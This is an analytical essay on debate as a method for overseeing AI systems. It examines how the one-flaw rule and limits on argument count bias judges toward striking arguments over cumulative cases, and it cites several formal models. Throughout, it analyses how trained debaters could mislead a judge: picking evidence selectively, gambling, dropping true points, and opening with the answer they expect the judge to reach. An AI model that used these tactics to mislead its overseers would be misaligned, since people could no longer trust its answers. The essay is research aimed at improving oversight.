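# Cumulative cases and single-point refutation in adversarial debate

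## Debate as an oversight method, and two kinds of case

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose answers people cannot check. Two AI systems answer a question and argue about it before a judge who could not settle the question alone. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) presented the method in *AI safety via debate* as a way to get honest answers from systems that know far more than the person supervising them.

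One doubt about debate is whether it favors a debater with one striking argument over a debater with many modest ones, whichever side is right. Suppose a judge has ten minutes to decide whether an old letter bearing a dead poet's signature is genuine. One debater says it is a forgery because it describes a journey on a railway line that opened two years after the letter's date. The other says it is genuine and offers twenty modest arguments, such as that the poet misspelled the same words, folded paper the same way, and used the same nickname for a sister. None of the twenty would convince anybody alone.

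### How the game works

Irving and colleagues start from the ways a person can supervise a machine. For some tasks, a person can demonstrate what to do and the machine can learn by imitation. For others, a person cannot perform the task but can still judge the result. Few people could control the joints of a strange robot well enough to make it do a backflip, for example, but anybody can tell a backflip from a fall. Supervision is harder when an answer has flaws too subtle for the person to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might have a hidden flaw too, so the critic needs its own critic, and so on. Debate extends this process by having two systems criticize each other until the point in dispute is small enough for a person to decide.

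Both agents see a question, and each chooses an answer to defend. They may choose the same one. They then take turns making brief statements up to a limit, after which the judge decides who won. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge that the winner is the agent who "said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, so one agent gains exactly what the other loses. The agents learn it through self-play, in which programs train against copies of themselves, as they have done to master Go and chess.

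"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice says that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate stops when one agent thinks nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind. It deliberately leaves out a great deal, including Bali's beaches and Alaska's pleasant summers, because the full reason for the right answer is an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate follows one path through it. If both players are strong, how that path ends is evidence about the whole tree, much as an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is better by watching one game and counting the score.

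The method depends on what the paper calls its central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical matter, and their evidence in 2018 was slight. Language models of the time could not sustain a debate, so the experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debate version, an honest player and a liar each committed to a digit and then took turns revealing three pixels apiece, and the judge sided with the honest player on 88.9% of the images. That figure dropped to 74.4% when the liar did not have to name a digit in advance. The result is encouraging but limited. A pixel cannot be false or exaggerated, and this judge took in all six at once, so the experiment left open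 how a judge copes with arguments that arrive one after another, some more memorable than others.

A bias in the judging would also affect the agent's answers after training, even without a debate. The user can then skip the argument and take the opening answer, because the agent has learned to open with answers it could defend. If striking arguments tend to win, the agent learns to prefer answers that have a striking argument for them, though the user would see only the answer.

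### Chains and cables

In a *chain argument*, every step must hold for the conclusion to have support. The railway argument is a short chain. It requires that the date on the letter is original, that the passage refers to that particular line, and that the line opened on the recorded date. In a *cumulative case*, many considerations support the same conclusion, though none is sufficient alone. The twenty details about the poet's habits make up such a case.

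The American philosopher Charles S. Peirce drew this contrast in *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities* (1868). He complained that Descartes and his followers had replaced the many-sided argumentation of the Middle Ages with a single thread of inference, which often depended on premises that nobody noticed. He thought philosophy should imitate the successful sciences, which relied more on the number and variety of their arguments than on the conclusiveness of any one. The Cartesians had built a chain no stronger than its weakest link. Peirce wanted philosophical reasoning to resemble "a cable whose fibers may be ever so slender", provided the fibres were numerous enough and closely connected.

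In *Informal Inference*, a section of his *Grammar of Assent* (1870), the theologian John Henry Newman held that people reach nearly all their certainties about concrete facts in this way, through a "cumulation of probabilities, independent of each other". His best example is the belief that Great Britain is an island. Most people who believe this have never sailed round the coast, but they learned it as children, every map agrees, nobody they know has ever questioned it, and the country's history and trade make no sense without it. Newman compared such reasoning to a regular polygon inside a circle. As its sides grow smaller and more numerous, the polygon comes as close to the circle as one likes but never coincides with it. The reasons for a concrete conclusion likewise close in on it without strictly proving it.

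Peirce's demand for closely connected fibres and Newman's demand for independent probabilities can be compatible. The considerations in a good cumulative case are connected because they all bear on the same conclusion, but they should be independent in the sense that they don't all go wrong for the same reason. Attaching numbers makes clear how much the strength of the case depends on this independence.

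### What many weak reasons add up to

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a claim with a 75% chance of being true has odds of 3 to 1. Evidence multiplies the odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose a certain misspelling appears in 60% of the poet's genuine letters and 40% of forgeries. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.4, or 1.5. Finding the misspelling is weak evidence that a letter is genuine, since it moves someone from even odds to 1.5 to 1, or from a probability of 50% to 60%.

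A second, independent detail of the same kind multiplies the odds by 1.5 again, to 2.25 to 1. Newman quotes the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler, who wrote that probable proofs taken together "not only increase the evidence, but multiply it". This is literally correct when the evidence is independent.

Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, which is easier to follow over many items. The logarithm of the odds is called the *log-odds*. In base ten, even odds have a log-odds of 0, odds of 10 to 1 have a log-odds of 1, and odds of 100 to 1 have a log-odds of 2. A likelihood ratio of 1.5 adds about 0.18 to the log-odds, whatever the starting odds, and this amount is the *strength* of the evidence. Ten such items add 1.76, as does one argument with a likelihood ratio of 58. An ideal judge would therefore give the ten weak items together the same weight as the one powerful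 argument. A debate format is biased towards one kind of case if two cases of equal total strength have unequal chances of winning.

In a chain of ten steps, by comparison, each step might be 95% likely given the steps before it. The probability that all ten hold is then 0.95^10, or about 60%. The conclusion could still be true if the chain breaks, so a listener who would give it even odds in that case should put it at about 80% overall. If an opponent refutes one step, the listener's estimate falls to 50%.

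Ten independent considerations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, take the same listener from even odds to about 58 to 1, or 98%. If an opponent removes one of them, the odds are still about 38 to 1, or 97%. If the opponent instead shows that it points the other way, the odds are about 26 to 1. An opponent would have to remove seven of the ten to bring the probability below 80%, where the chain stood before any attack. A single argument with a likelihood ratio of 58 also takes the listener to 58 to 1, but a successful refutation returns the listener to even odds.

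Nobody measures the ratio of 1.5 used in these sums. I. J. Good's *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950) describes his theory as following precise rules but taking subjective judgements as its raw material. A debater who slightly raises each of ten judgements can therefore produce a large total from very little evidence. With ratios of 1.2 instead of 1.5, the ten considerations yield odds of only about 6 to 1.

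The other, more serious warning concerns independence. Suppose one forgery in a thousand is the work of an expert who has studied the poet and always reproduces all ten traits. The likelihood ratio for any single trait is still about 1.5, but the ratio for all ten together falls from 58 to about 5.5, because most forgeries with all ten traits are now the expert's. If the expert produces one forgery in a hundred, the full set of traits becomes slight evidence against the letter, since only about six genuine letters in a thousand would show all ten.

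Newman saw the same danger in his own example. Everybody says that Britain is an island, but he wrote that perhaps we all believe it on one another's credit. The cases he trusted drew on separate sources, like the astronomer's reasons for the earth's rotation, which rest on different principles. A cumulative case can therefore have a weak link if its considerations share a source. An opponent who shows that they do damages all of them with one objection, and a fair judge should give that objection great weight, much more than an objection showing that one trait out of ten is doubtful.

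### Easy to present, easy to attack

People who worry that debate rewards striking arguments often confuse which case is easier to present with which is easier to attack.

The striking argument has an obvious advantage in presentation. Its defender can spend all ten minutes on the railway, explaining the timetable and answering doubts. The defender of the twenty details has thirty seconds for each, and less once replies begin. The next morning the judge will probably remember the railway, and may remember three or four of the details. This advantage doesn't depend on how strong the argument is, since a vivid argument can have a likelihood ratio of 2 while a tedious one has a ratio of 50.

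Newman thought there was a more basic problem than lack of time. He argued that a person convinced by a cumulative case has grasped it as a whole and could not list every consideration that played a part. He was as certain that he would die as that he was alive, but he wondered how well he could defend his grounds under cross-examination. If he is right, a debater with a cumulative case can present only part of it. This is a disadvantage, though perhaps an acceptable one when the debater is an AI system, because debate is meant to let a person check the system's reasons, and nobody can check a reason that the system cannot state. Newman also conceded that what counts as proof for one mind may not count for another, and a standard of proof that varies between people is an uncomfortable basis for oversight.

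The railway argument, however, is easier to attack, because the opponent can spend all the remaining time on a single point. If the date at the top is in a different ink because a later owner added it, the argument fails and its defender has nothing else to offer. The opponent can't refute the twenty details all at once unless they share a source, so five good refutations would still leave fifteen details unanswered.

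So a striking argument may gain from the way debate presents a case and lose from the way debate tests it, and any assessment of debate has to consider both. Irving and colleagues' central claim is about testing, and it looks more plausible for some lies than for others. A false but striking argument is vulnerable to a single decisive reply, while a false cumulative case might consist of twenty small exaggerations, each tedious to correct and hardly worth the time. A true cumulative case, though, has the resistance to attack that the arithmetic implies only if the judge does the arithmetic, and Irving and colleagues proposed that exposing a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments should be enough to win.

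## The rule that one refuted point can decide a debate

In the design by Irving and colleagues, a debate follows a single line of argument, and exposing one flaw is enough to win. Both features work best when the answer depends on one decisive fact, which a cumulative case does not have.

### A single line of argument

In the holiday debate, Alice answered Bob's suggestion of Bali by saying that the traveller's passport would not arrive in time. Irving and colleagues say that if she had instead replied, "Wait, no, Hawaii!", Bob should win, even if Hawaii would be the best holiday of all. They reason that Bali was a good enough answer to her original suggestion of Alaska, and that an agent that switches arguments has admitted defeat. They accept that this rule would be unnatural for people, who learn from each other as they talk, but they are describing agents at the end of training, when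 each should already be using the best arguments it has.

One line of argument can settle a question with many sides. The simplest case is a debate of two statements, in which Alice names a destination, Bob names another, and the judge picks the better one. Bob can win by naming a better destination unless Alice has named the best one, so the best destination is her only safe choice. By comparing two destinations, the judge has in effect searched all of them.

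Longer debates work the same way. If Alice's answer is right, she has a good reply to any objection Bob chooses. If her answer is wrong, at least one objection has no good reply, and a strong opponent will choose that one. With ten possible statements at each turn, a debate of six turns could go a million ways, but the judge has to read only one of them. Irving and colleagues prove a version of this for perfect players and an idealized judge that is a simple algorithm. Under those conditions, debates of manageable length can settle any problem that a computer could solve with a manageable amount of memory, no matter how long the computer would take. They present the proof as an analogy and don't expect real systems to achieve so much.

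The holiday question is unusually easy to settle by refuting one point. A traveller who can't get a passport can't go to Bali, so the beaches no longer matter. If the traveller had a passport, the choice would depend on the weather, the price, the flight, the food and many other things, and no single reply would settle it.

Irving and colleagues come close to describing this problem when they discuss how an agent might admit ignorance. Alice could argue that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare with confidence. To defeat her, Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that the judge could not set against some incomparable advantage of Alaska. If Bali is better in many small ways and Alaska in a few, Bob may have no such advantage. The debate would then end in an admission of ignorance, although a judge who could weigh everything might clearly prefer Bali.

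### One flaw is enough

*Single-point refutation* means winning a debate by showing that one of the opponent's points is false or overstated. Irving and colleagues contrast it with competitive debating, where debaters lose credit for arguments they leave unanswered.

The rule is meant to keep debates from growing too long. Suppose Alice gives five arguments and Bob must answer each with five of his own. Bob makes 25 statements, Alice then needs 125, and the judge soon has to read the whole tree of arguments, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary. If Bob can instead choose one argument to attack, and Alice can choose one part of his attack to answer, the debate follows a single path through the most contentious points.

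The rule works well in their example of checking a mathematical proof that runs to thousands of pages and uses mathematics the judge has never seen. Alice says that the proof is wrong and that its first mistake is a particular lemma on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem. They continue until they disagree about a single inference that the judge can check. The judge loses nothing by ignoring the other pages, because a proof is a chain argument.

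Irving and colleagues expect some judges to resist the rule. If Bob makes one emotionally convincing point and one less convincing point, and Alice shows that the less convincing one was misleading, the judge may be tempted to go on believing the other. Irving and colleagues suggest explicit instructions to prevent this. They would also have the judge punish a misleading statement even when exposing it does not answer the original question.

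But whether the judge is making a mistake depends on how Bob's points are related. The judge should give up both points if the convincing one relies on the misleading one, but is right to keep believing the convincing one if they are independent. The judge also can't infer much from Alice's choice of target. She may have left the convincing point alone because it was sound, or because the other was easier to attack and she needed to refute only one.

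### Twenty points and one refutation

Suppose each of the twenty details about the dead poet's letter has a likelihood ratio of 1.3, and the details are independent. Starting from even odds, the details together give odds of 1.3^20, or about 190 to 1, that the letter is genuine. The opponent then shows that one detail is mistaken, because the poet did not fold his paper that way. Under the one-flaw rule, the opponent wins the debate, even though the other nineteen details still give odds of about 146 to 1 and the probability that the letter is genuine has fallen only from 99.5% to 99.3%.

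The rule therefore treats a cumulative case as if it were a chain, which fails when any link breaks. Such a case is closer to what Peirce called a cable, because the remaining points can still support the conclusion after one is refuted.

In *Many weak arguments vs. one relatively strong argument*, Sinick (2013) writes that his opinions on hard questions kept changing when he based each on one fairly strong argument. He came to think that many independent weak arguments were a better basis. One of his examples is the claim that students who take a quantitative degree can expect to earn more. He gives six arguments for it, including that graduates in these subjects do earn more and that several well-paid professions require quantitative skills. He also gives counterarguments to all six. For instance, the graduates might have earned more anyway.

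If each of the six arguments independently has a 50% chance of failing against its counterarguments, the chance that all six fail is about 1.5%. Sinick notes that the counterarguments overlap somewhat, and he settles on about 90% confidence in the claim. An opponent in a one-flaw debate would need to defeat only one of the six arguments, and the chance of that is about 98% on the same assumptions. Sinick's figures are rough guesses, but they show that someone defending a well-supported claim could be almost certain to lose under this rule.

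The rule's effect depends heavily on what the judge counts as a flaw. If the debater presented the misspelling as weak evidence, the fact that many forgers make it too is not a flaw in the point. If only false statements counted as flaws, a careful debater could give twenty weak points and lose none. But each point is still a chance to get a detail wrong, and judges may not reliably distinguish a weak point from a refuted one.

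### What agents would learn to say

An agent that trains under this rule will learn to leave out points that are true but weak. Suppose each of the twenty points has a 5% chance of containing an error that the opponent can expose, and one exposed error loses the debate. The chance that the opponent exposes no errors in the twenty points is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Suppose also that if no error is exposed, the judge sides with the debater with a probability equal to the strength of the case presented. The debater then does best by presenting only five of the twenty points, which wins about 61% of the time. Those five make a much weaker case, with odds of about 3.7 to 1, but they are less likely to contain an error that the opponent can expose.

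A single argument with a likelihood ratio of 190 would do better than those five points if the opponent had less than about a 39% chance of refuting it. So the rule can favor one argument that is refuted a third of the time over twenty arguments that are each refuted 5% of the time. A judge who just ignored refuted points would side with the twenty-point case about 99% of the time.

Each additional point also helps the debater less than the one before. If the odds are already 10 to 1 in the debater's favor, another point with a likelihood ratio of 1.3 raises the probability from 90.9% to 92.9%. It is worth including only if the chance that the opponent can refute it is below about 2%. A debater with a fairly good case should therefore stop adding points, even if fifteen more true ones are available.

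The debater should also lead with the point that is hardest to attack, which may not be the strongest evidence. An expert's opinion of the handwriting might be the best evidence about the letter, but it gives an opponent plenty to dispute. The sister's nickname is weaker evidence but easy to confirm. A vague point, such as the claim that the letter sounds like the poet, may be safer still, because nobody can prove it wrong. The rule would encourage precision only if the judge discounted such vague points.

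Scoring a debate only as a win or a loss may also encourage gambling. Irving and colleagues point out that a Go player who is behind will often start a large fight, which worsens the expected score but improves the chance of winning. They expect a losing debater to gamble in the same way. It might search for a subtle argument that could prove important, which would be useful, but it might also mislead the judge. They suggest that the judge could give Alice a score between −1 and 1 and give Bob the opposite score, which would penalize gambles that worsen her expected result. A graded score could also help a debater with a cumulative case, since losing one of twenty equal points could take away a twentieth of the credit instead of losing the whole debate. But the judge would then have to estimate how strong each case is, which is harder than naming a winner.

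Irving and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is "subtle" when an argument is fundamentally probabilistic and combines several weak sources of evidence into a strong case. They suggest having debaters state their confidence in each point. They also say that such debates must be tested in experiments before anyone can trust them, because people often judge probabilistic arguments badly. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a later design in which the attacker can also win by showing that a claim is unreasonably sensitive to single pieces of evidence.

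### Why a long list deserves suspicion

There is nevertheless a good case for the rule. A capable AI system can produce weak points for almost any answer faster than anybody can check them. A rigorous argument for a false answer is much harder to produce. Suppose a dishonest debater offers twenty worthless points, each presented with a likelihood ratio of 1.3, and the opponent has time to refute five. A judge who strikes out those five and believes the other fifteen is left with odds of about 51 to 1 for a false answer. A debater that expects to lose five points can start with twenty-five to keep twenty. Under the one-flaw rule, a longer list gives the opponent more to attack.

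The rule can also be useful in training without weighing the evidence correctly in every debate, provided it makes honesty the winning strategy. An honest debater who knew which of its points were sound would never include a bad one, so a bad point would suggest dishonesty or carelessness, and the judge could reasonably hold it against the whole case. Judges can also decide whether one statement is false more easily than they can compare the total weight of two long cases. I think this is the best argument for the rule, but it assumes that debaters know which of their points are sound. A debater with twenty uncertain pieces of evidence often can't know this, and can make an honest mistake about one of them.

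Selection is another reason to distrust long lists. Suppose a question has 100 pieces of evidence on each side, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 in favor of its side. Together, they leave the odds unchanged. But a debater who picks twenty favorable items can present a case with a combined likelihood ratio of 1.2^20, or about 38 to 1. The opponent can make an equally strong case for the other answer, and every item on both lists might be true. The judge goes wrong by treating a chosen sample as all the evidence, or as a random part of it.

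Shared sources can also make a long list look stronger than it is. If n equally strong items have errors with an average correlation of r, they carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent items. For twenty items and a correlation of 0.3, that is 20 / 6.7, or about three. If each item has a likelihood ratio of 1.3, the apparent odds of 190 to 1 shrink to about 2.2 to 1. Even a hundred items would carry only about as much information as 3.3 independent ones, and no number could carry more than 3.4 would.

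Sinick himself suspected that this is usually why reasoning from many weak arguments fails. He imagined an investor who likes a startup because its sector is growing, colleagues recommend the sector, impressive people are joining it, and the project looks good. All four might result from a bubble. In that case, the sector is growing because of the bubble, the colleagues haven't noticed it, the impressive people are following everybody else, and the excitement has affected the investor's own view of the project.

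Selection and shared sources are good reasons to distrust a long list, but weaker reasons to adopt the one-flaw rule. An opponent can find no false statement in twenty true items picked from a balanced pool, or in the investor's four observations. If only false statements count as flaws, a misleading list can pass while an honest list with one mistake loses. The rule helps with these problems mainly by discouraging long lists of any kind.

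Shortening the list doesn't remove selection either, since a debater can search for one striking argument. When a claim is false, the chance that an item of evidence will favor it by a ratio of 58 or more is at most 1 in 58. A pool of 200 items could still contain about three that do, and a debater who needs only one will use the best of them.

### What the opponent can do about it

The opponent may be able to deal with both problems without the one-flaw rule. If Alice picks twenty items from a balanced pool, Bob can present twenty from the other side, and the judge returns to even odds. If Alice's items share a source, Bob can point that out, which in the correlation example would reduce the odds from 190:1 to about 2:1. Bob would then do best to look for the objection that most damages the case, whereas the one-flaw rule encourages him to look for the easiest one.

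This reply works only if Bob knows about the missing evidence or the shared source. Irving and colleagues give some reason to expect that he would. Both debaters can be copies of the same network, and each could have access to the other's internal computations. Irving and colleagues think this would make intentional lies trivial to discover, though perhaps not to refute. Bob might therefore know that Alice had picked her twenty items carefully and still be unable to prove it to the judge. If neither agent has noticed the bubble, access to Alice's computations won't help him.

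Even a well-informed opponent may not be able to show the judge which side has more evidence. Suppose 160 of the 200 items in the pool support Alice's answer and 40 support Bob's. Each debater can still present twenty good items. The two lists will look equally strong, and the judge will return to even odds even though four-fifths of the evidence favors Alice. Bob's list would correct the judge's impression if the pool were balanced, but here it misleads the judge.

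Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, study this situation mathematically. They imagine a politician who wants to know whether increases in the minimum wage have been associated with higher or lower productivity. Two economists with opposite biases know all the historical cases, and the politician has time to check four examples from each. An economist who submits a false example loses at once. But both can find four true examples, so even with perfect checking, a rule against false points does not reveal which side has more evidence.

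The proposed solution is to measure how much choice each economist has. For example, the politician might announce a preference for examples from countries with seven letters in their names. This has nothing to do with wages, but the economist with more examples is more likely to have some that qualify. If the economists can't see each other's evidence, the politician can put all possible submissions in a random order and favor whichever economist submits the higher-ranked one. Suppose one side has 32 supporting cases and the other has 8. If each economist submitted a single case, the side with less evidence would win 8 times in 40, or 20% of the time. If each submitted a set of four, the stronger side would have 35,960 sets to choose from and the weaker side 70, so the weaker side would win only about once in 500 debates. But the politician would have to rank about 65 million possible sets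 of four.

When the debaters know each other's evidence, Heckett and Conitzer show that the best achievable error rate falls faster than any fixed power of the ratio between the two sides' options. When the evidence is private, they guarantee only an error rate that falls in proportion to that ratio, and they construct a game in which no rule does better. Their method also counts options without weighing them. It suits historical cases, which nobody can invent, if they are of roughly equal importance. It would do little against a debater who can make up new weak arguments at will, or whose hundred examples all come from one unreliable survey.

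Another approach is to have the judge evaluate the entire argument instead of a single deciding point. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, a report on experiments at the AI company Anthropic, describes a plan to do this, developed there and at New York University. The planners expected the change to make debate "less brittle", but they also expected that some questions would take enormous resources to resolve and that others might be impossible to resolve.

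In the experiment, two copies of a language model argued for different answers to a question about a long text that the judge, another model, could not see. Each gave one statement without seeing the other's, so neither could refute a specific point, but a program showed the judge which quotations were genuine. The judge's accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7% during training, while a judge that saw only the question and the two answers stayed at about 67%. Reading whole arguments therefore helped this judge, but the texts were short enough for a debater to quote the important passages. In the thousand-page proof, a judge would still need someone to point out the page with the error.

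## What a limit on the number of arguments does to many small considerations

Even a judge who weighs every argument fairly has to stop listening at some point, and recent experiments keep debates short. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), language models argue for three rounds under a word limit. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), two models accuse different suspects in a story and share six turns. Both models draw on the same fixed pool of evidence. Each opens with the facts that suit its side and may not add new evidence during the rebuttals.

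Under a limit on the number of arguments, a debater with one strong fact can still present it, but a debater with forty weak ones may have to leave most of them out. Kovařík and Carey (2019) use a model to show how much difference this makes in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*. Its debaters can't lie, exaggerate or refute each other, so the effect of the limit is easy to see.

### A debate that consists only of facts

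Kovařík and Carey describe the world as a list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The question asks for a number that depends on those features, such as the probability that a letter is a forgery. They call their game *feature debate*, and it has four steps:

1. Both debaters see every feature, and each chooses an answer without seeing the other's.
2. They take turns revealing the value of one feature, never repeating one, until each has revealed N of them.
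3. The judge, who starts with correct prior probabilities, updates correctly on these 2N values and arrives at an estimate.
4. Each debater scores the distance from the judge's estimate to the opponent's answer, minus the distance from the estimate to their own. The debater whose answer is closer to the estimate therefore wins.

The model leaves out lying because the judge can check one feature per debate. If a debater stated a false value, the opponent would point it out, and the judge would check it and penalize the liar, so a debater would never gain by lying. Without lying, the model has no refutation either, since an opponent can't rebut a true statement about a feature and can only reveal other features.

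The judge treats the revealed features as if they had come up by chance, although the debaters chose them. This is its only weakness, and it does no harm if the debate is long enough. Kovařík and Carey prove that the debate gives the right answer whenever the answer depends on at most N features, because either debater could then reveal all of them alone.

### One strong fact against forty weak ones

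Kovařík and Carey separately consider the case where features are independent pieces of evidence. They think this is a reasonable approximation for weighing the pros and cons of a car, and an especially good one for reading independent people's replies to a questionnaire. Each feature then supports a higher answer, supports a lower answer, or is irrelevant, and its strength is added to or subtracted from the log-odds accordingly.

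Each debater does best by revealing the N strongest facts that favor their side, adding irrelevant facts only if they have fewer than N. The judge's final log-odds are therefore the prior log-odds plus the combined strength of the N strongest facts on one side, minus that of the N strongest on the other.

Suppose Alice argues that the poet's letter is a forgery, Bob argues that it is genuine, and the judge starts at even odds. An argument's strength is the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio. Alice's only argument is the railway, which has a strength of 3 (a likelihood ratio of about 20). Bob has forty details about the poet's habits, each with a strength of 0.2 (a ratio of about 1.22), for a total of 8.

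If each debater may reveal five facts, Alice reveals the railway and four irrelevant facts, such as the color of the envelope. Bob reveals five details with a total strength of 1. The judge ends with log-odds of 2 and thinks the letter is a forgery with a probability of 88%. All the evidence together would give log-odds of 3 − 8 = −5, or a probability below 1%. The result changes slowly as the limit rises:

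| Facts per debater | Log-odds of forgery | Probability of forgery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 94% |
| 5 | 2 | 88% |
| 10 | 1 | 73% |
| 15 | 0 | 50% |
| 20 | −1 | 27% |
| 40 | −5 | 0.7% |

Bob needs fifteen facts to match Alice's one. Until he has presented them, the judge sides with Alice, even though she has nothing more to say and Bob has most of his case left.

The judge's error, measured in log-odds, is the difference between the weight of evidence each side left out. When each side presents five facts, Alice leaves out nothing and Bob leaves out 35 details worth 7 in total, so the judge's log-odds are too high by 7. If Alice also had 35 such weak facts left over, the omissions would cancel and the judge's log-odds would be correct. A short debate can therefore work well even when it leaves out most of the evidence, provided it leaves out about as much on each side.

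The limit can also favor one side when both cases are equally strong. Suppose Bob has only fifteen details, so that each side's evidence is worth 3 in total. A judge who heard everything would stay at 50%, but one who hears five facts from each side still ends at 88% for forgery. When the totals are equal, the limit helps whichever side can fit more of its evidence into N facts.

Agents trained in such debates would learn to give the judge's mistaken answer from the start. Kovařík and Carey show that when the evidence is independent, both debaters open with the estimate the judge will reach in the only equilibrium. In the example, both would answer 88%, although both know all forty details. An honest debater who answered 0.7% would lose to an opponent who answered 88%, by 0.87 points out of a possible 1.

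Alice's irrelevant facts let her use her spare turns without helping Bob. If every feature of the letter were evidence for one side or the other, she would have to spend those turns revealing Bob's details. The judge would then be at 77% after five facts each, and the two sides would draw level after eight instead of fifteen. A rule that lets debaters pass has the same effect, because the one with the shorter case can avoid helping the other side.

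Most real debates limit the number of words, not the number of facts, so it matters how much evidence a debater can fit within the limit. If Bob has 600 words and each detail takes 30, he can present 20 details and win. If each takes 60, because he has to explain why the poet's spelling was unusual, he can present only 10 and loses.

### What a judge could learn from what is missing

The judge could notice that the debate was too short to settle the question. Suppose the judge knows that 41 facts bear on the letter and that both debaters start with their strongest. After five facts each, the judge has heard about the railway and five details, so 35 relevant facts remain. Alice has none left, or she would not have talked about the envelope. So all 35 favor Bob, and none can be stronger than 0.2, the strength of his fifth. The full evidence might therefore move the log-odds from 2 to as low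 as −5. A judge who worked this out would report a probability between 0.7% and 88%.

Kovařík and Carey give a general bound of this kind. They take the stronger of the last facts that the two debaters revealed and multiply its strength by the number of features not yet revealed, which they count as the total number of relevant features minus 2N. In the example, the strength would be Bob's 0.2 and the count would be 41 − 10 = 31. That count is too low because four of the ten facts the judge heard were irrelevant. Subtracting only the six relevant ones gives 41 − 6 = 35.

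The bound also depends on the order of presentation. If Alice saved the railway for her last turn, the judge would know only that her remaining facts were no stronger than 3, and 35 facts of that strength could justify almost any conclusion. The judge could discourage this by penalizing a debater who reveals a stronger fact after a weaker one. The judge would also need to know that there are 41 relevant facts, and it is harder to see how, since knowing that number already requires knowing a good deal about the question.

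Kovařík and Carey also use the strongest-first order to save time. After one fact each, the judge's log-odds are 2.8, and Bob's four remaining turns can lower them by at most 0.8. The judge could stop there, since Alice is certain to win the five-fact debate. This would save eight turns but leave the judge just as wrong.

A judge can do more by deciding in advance how to interpret the debaters' choices. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) studies a listener who must choose between two outcomes. Each of five equally weighted considerations supports one outcome, and the right outcome is the one that at least three of them support. The speakers can't lie, but the listener has time for only two arguments.

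One of their examples concerns two television channels and an expert's reports on which had the better programs on each of the five weekdays. Suppose a speaker who favors channel A may present two reports. If any two favorable reports persuade the listener, the speaker wins wrongly whenever exactly two reports favor channel A, which happens in 10 of the 32 possible combinations.

The listener can do better by demanding either two favorable reports from Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, or favorable reports from both Thursday and Friday. A speaker with three favorable reports can always meet this demand, because at least two of them must fall in the same group. A speaker with only two can meet it in just four of the ten possible cases. The demand helps because it is harder to meet by luck, not because Monday and Tuesday are better evidence than Monday and Thursday.

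Glazer and Rubinstein prove that some mistakes are unavoidable when speakers can only reveal facts in their own favor. Their example has five equally weighted considerations, each favoring one side or the other, which gives 32 combinations. The best rule lets one side make an argument and the other reply, and it leads to the wrong decision in 3 of the 32. Under one such rule, a debater who opens with the first consideration loses only if the opponent answers with the second. Answering with the third, fourth or fifth fails, even though they have the same weight, because the listener infers that the opponent did not have the second.

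People seem to make similar inferences. When Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students whether Wednesday's or Thursday's report was the better reply to Tuesday's, about 69% chose Wednesday's. Skipping Wednesday suggests that Wednesday's report favored the other side. The sample is small, and the students were choosing a reply instead of judging a debate, but the result suggests that people don't always take arguments at face value.

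Heckett and Conitzer take this idea further for economists who know each other's evidence. Their politician, who can check only four examples from each economist, randomly marks about one in 220 of all possible sets of four examples for each economist. A marked set beats an unmarked one, and for every pair of marked sets the politician tosses a coin in advance to decide which wins. The economist with 32 supporting cases can choose from about 162 marked sets. The economist with eight cases usually has none, and seldom more than one.

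If the weaker economist has a marked set, each of the stronger economist's 162 marked sets has an even chance of beating it, so at least one almost certainly will. This procedure picks the economist with more evidence at least 99.99% of the time, even though the politician hears only four examples from each side in every debate.

A similar procedure would correct a bias against numerous considerations and let Bob win with his forty details. But because it ignores how strong the considerations are, it would also let him win if each detail had a strength of only 0.05, for a total of 2, in which case Alice's railway should win.

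### When the honest case is a chain

The limit does not always favor chain arguments over cumulative ones. Kovařík and Carey call a question *unfair* if one side needs more complex arguments than the other. Their example is a claim that is true only if all K features have the right values.

Suppose the letter is genuine only if it passed through ten recorded sales between the poet's family and its present owner, and the judge gives each sale a 50% chance of having happened. All ten took place, so Bob is right that the letter is genuine. If he may reveal five facts, he can establish five of the sales, but the judge will still see only a 1 in 32 chance, or about 3%, that the other five all happened. Even if Bob could confirm nine sales, the judge would put the chance that the letter is genuine at only 50%.

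Alice, meanwhile, needs no evidence. She can talk about the envelope again, as long as she doesn't mention the sales. If one sale had been invented, she could win by revealing it, so her case is short whether she is right or wrong.

How badly this hurts Bob depends on how likely the judge thinks the missing links are. If each sale were independently 95% likely, the judge would start at about 60% and reach 77% after learning that five of them took place. At the other extreme, the judge may start almost certain that each link is false. Kovařík and Carey use such a case to prove that a debate with N facts per side can be completely wrong about a question that depends on N + 1. The judge gives no credence to a true claim until all N + 1 facts have been presented, and the debate ends before the last one can be.

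A short debate favors the side that needs the fewest facts to convince the judge. The railway is enough by itself, while Bob needs sixteen of his forty details, or all ten of his sales. The judge's prior matters as much as the arguments, because a debater whom the judge already believes needs no facts.

The ten sales are a problem mainly because feature debate requires Bob to list them. Without that requirement, he could claim that all ten took place and challenge Alice to name one that did not. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that when debaters can state whole computations and challenge single steps, the number of checks a judge needs grows only logarithmically with the size of the computation.

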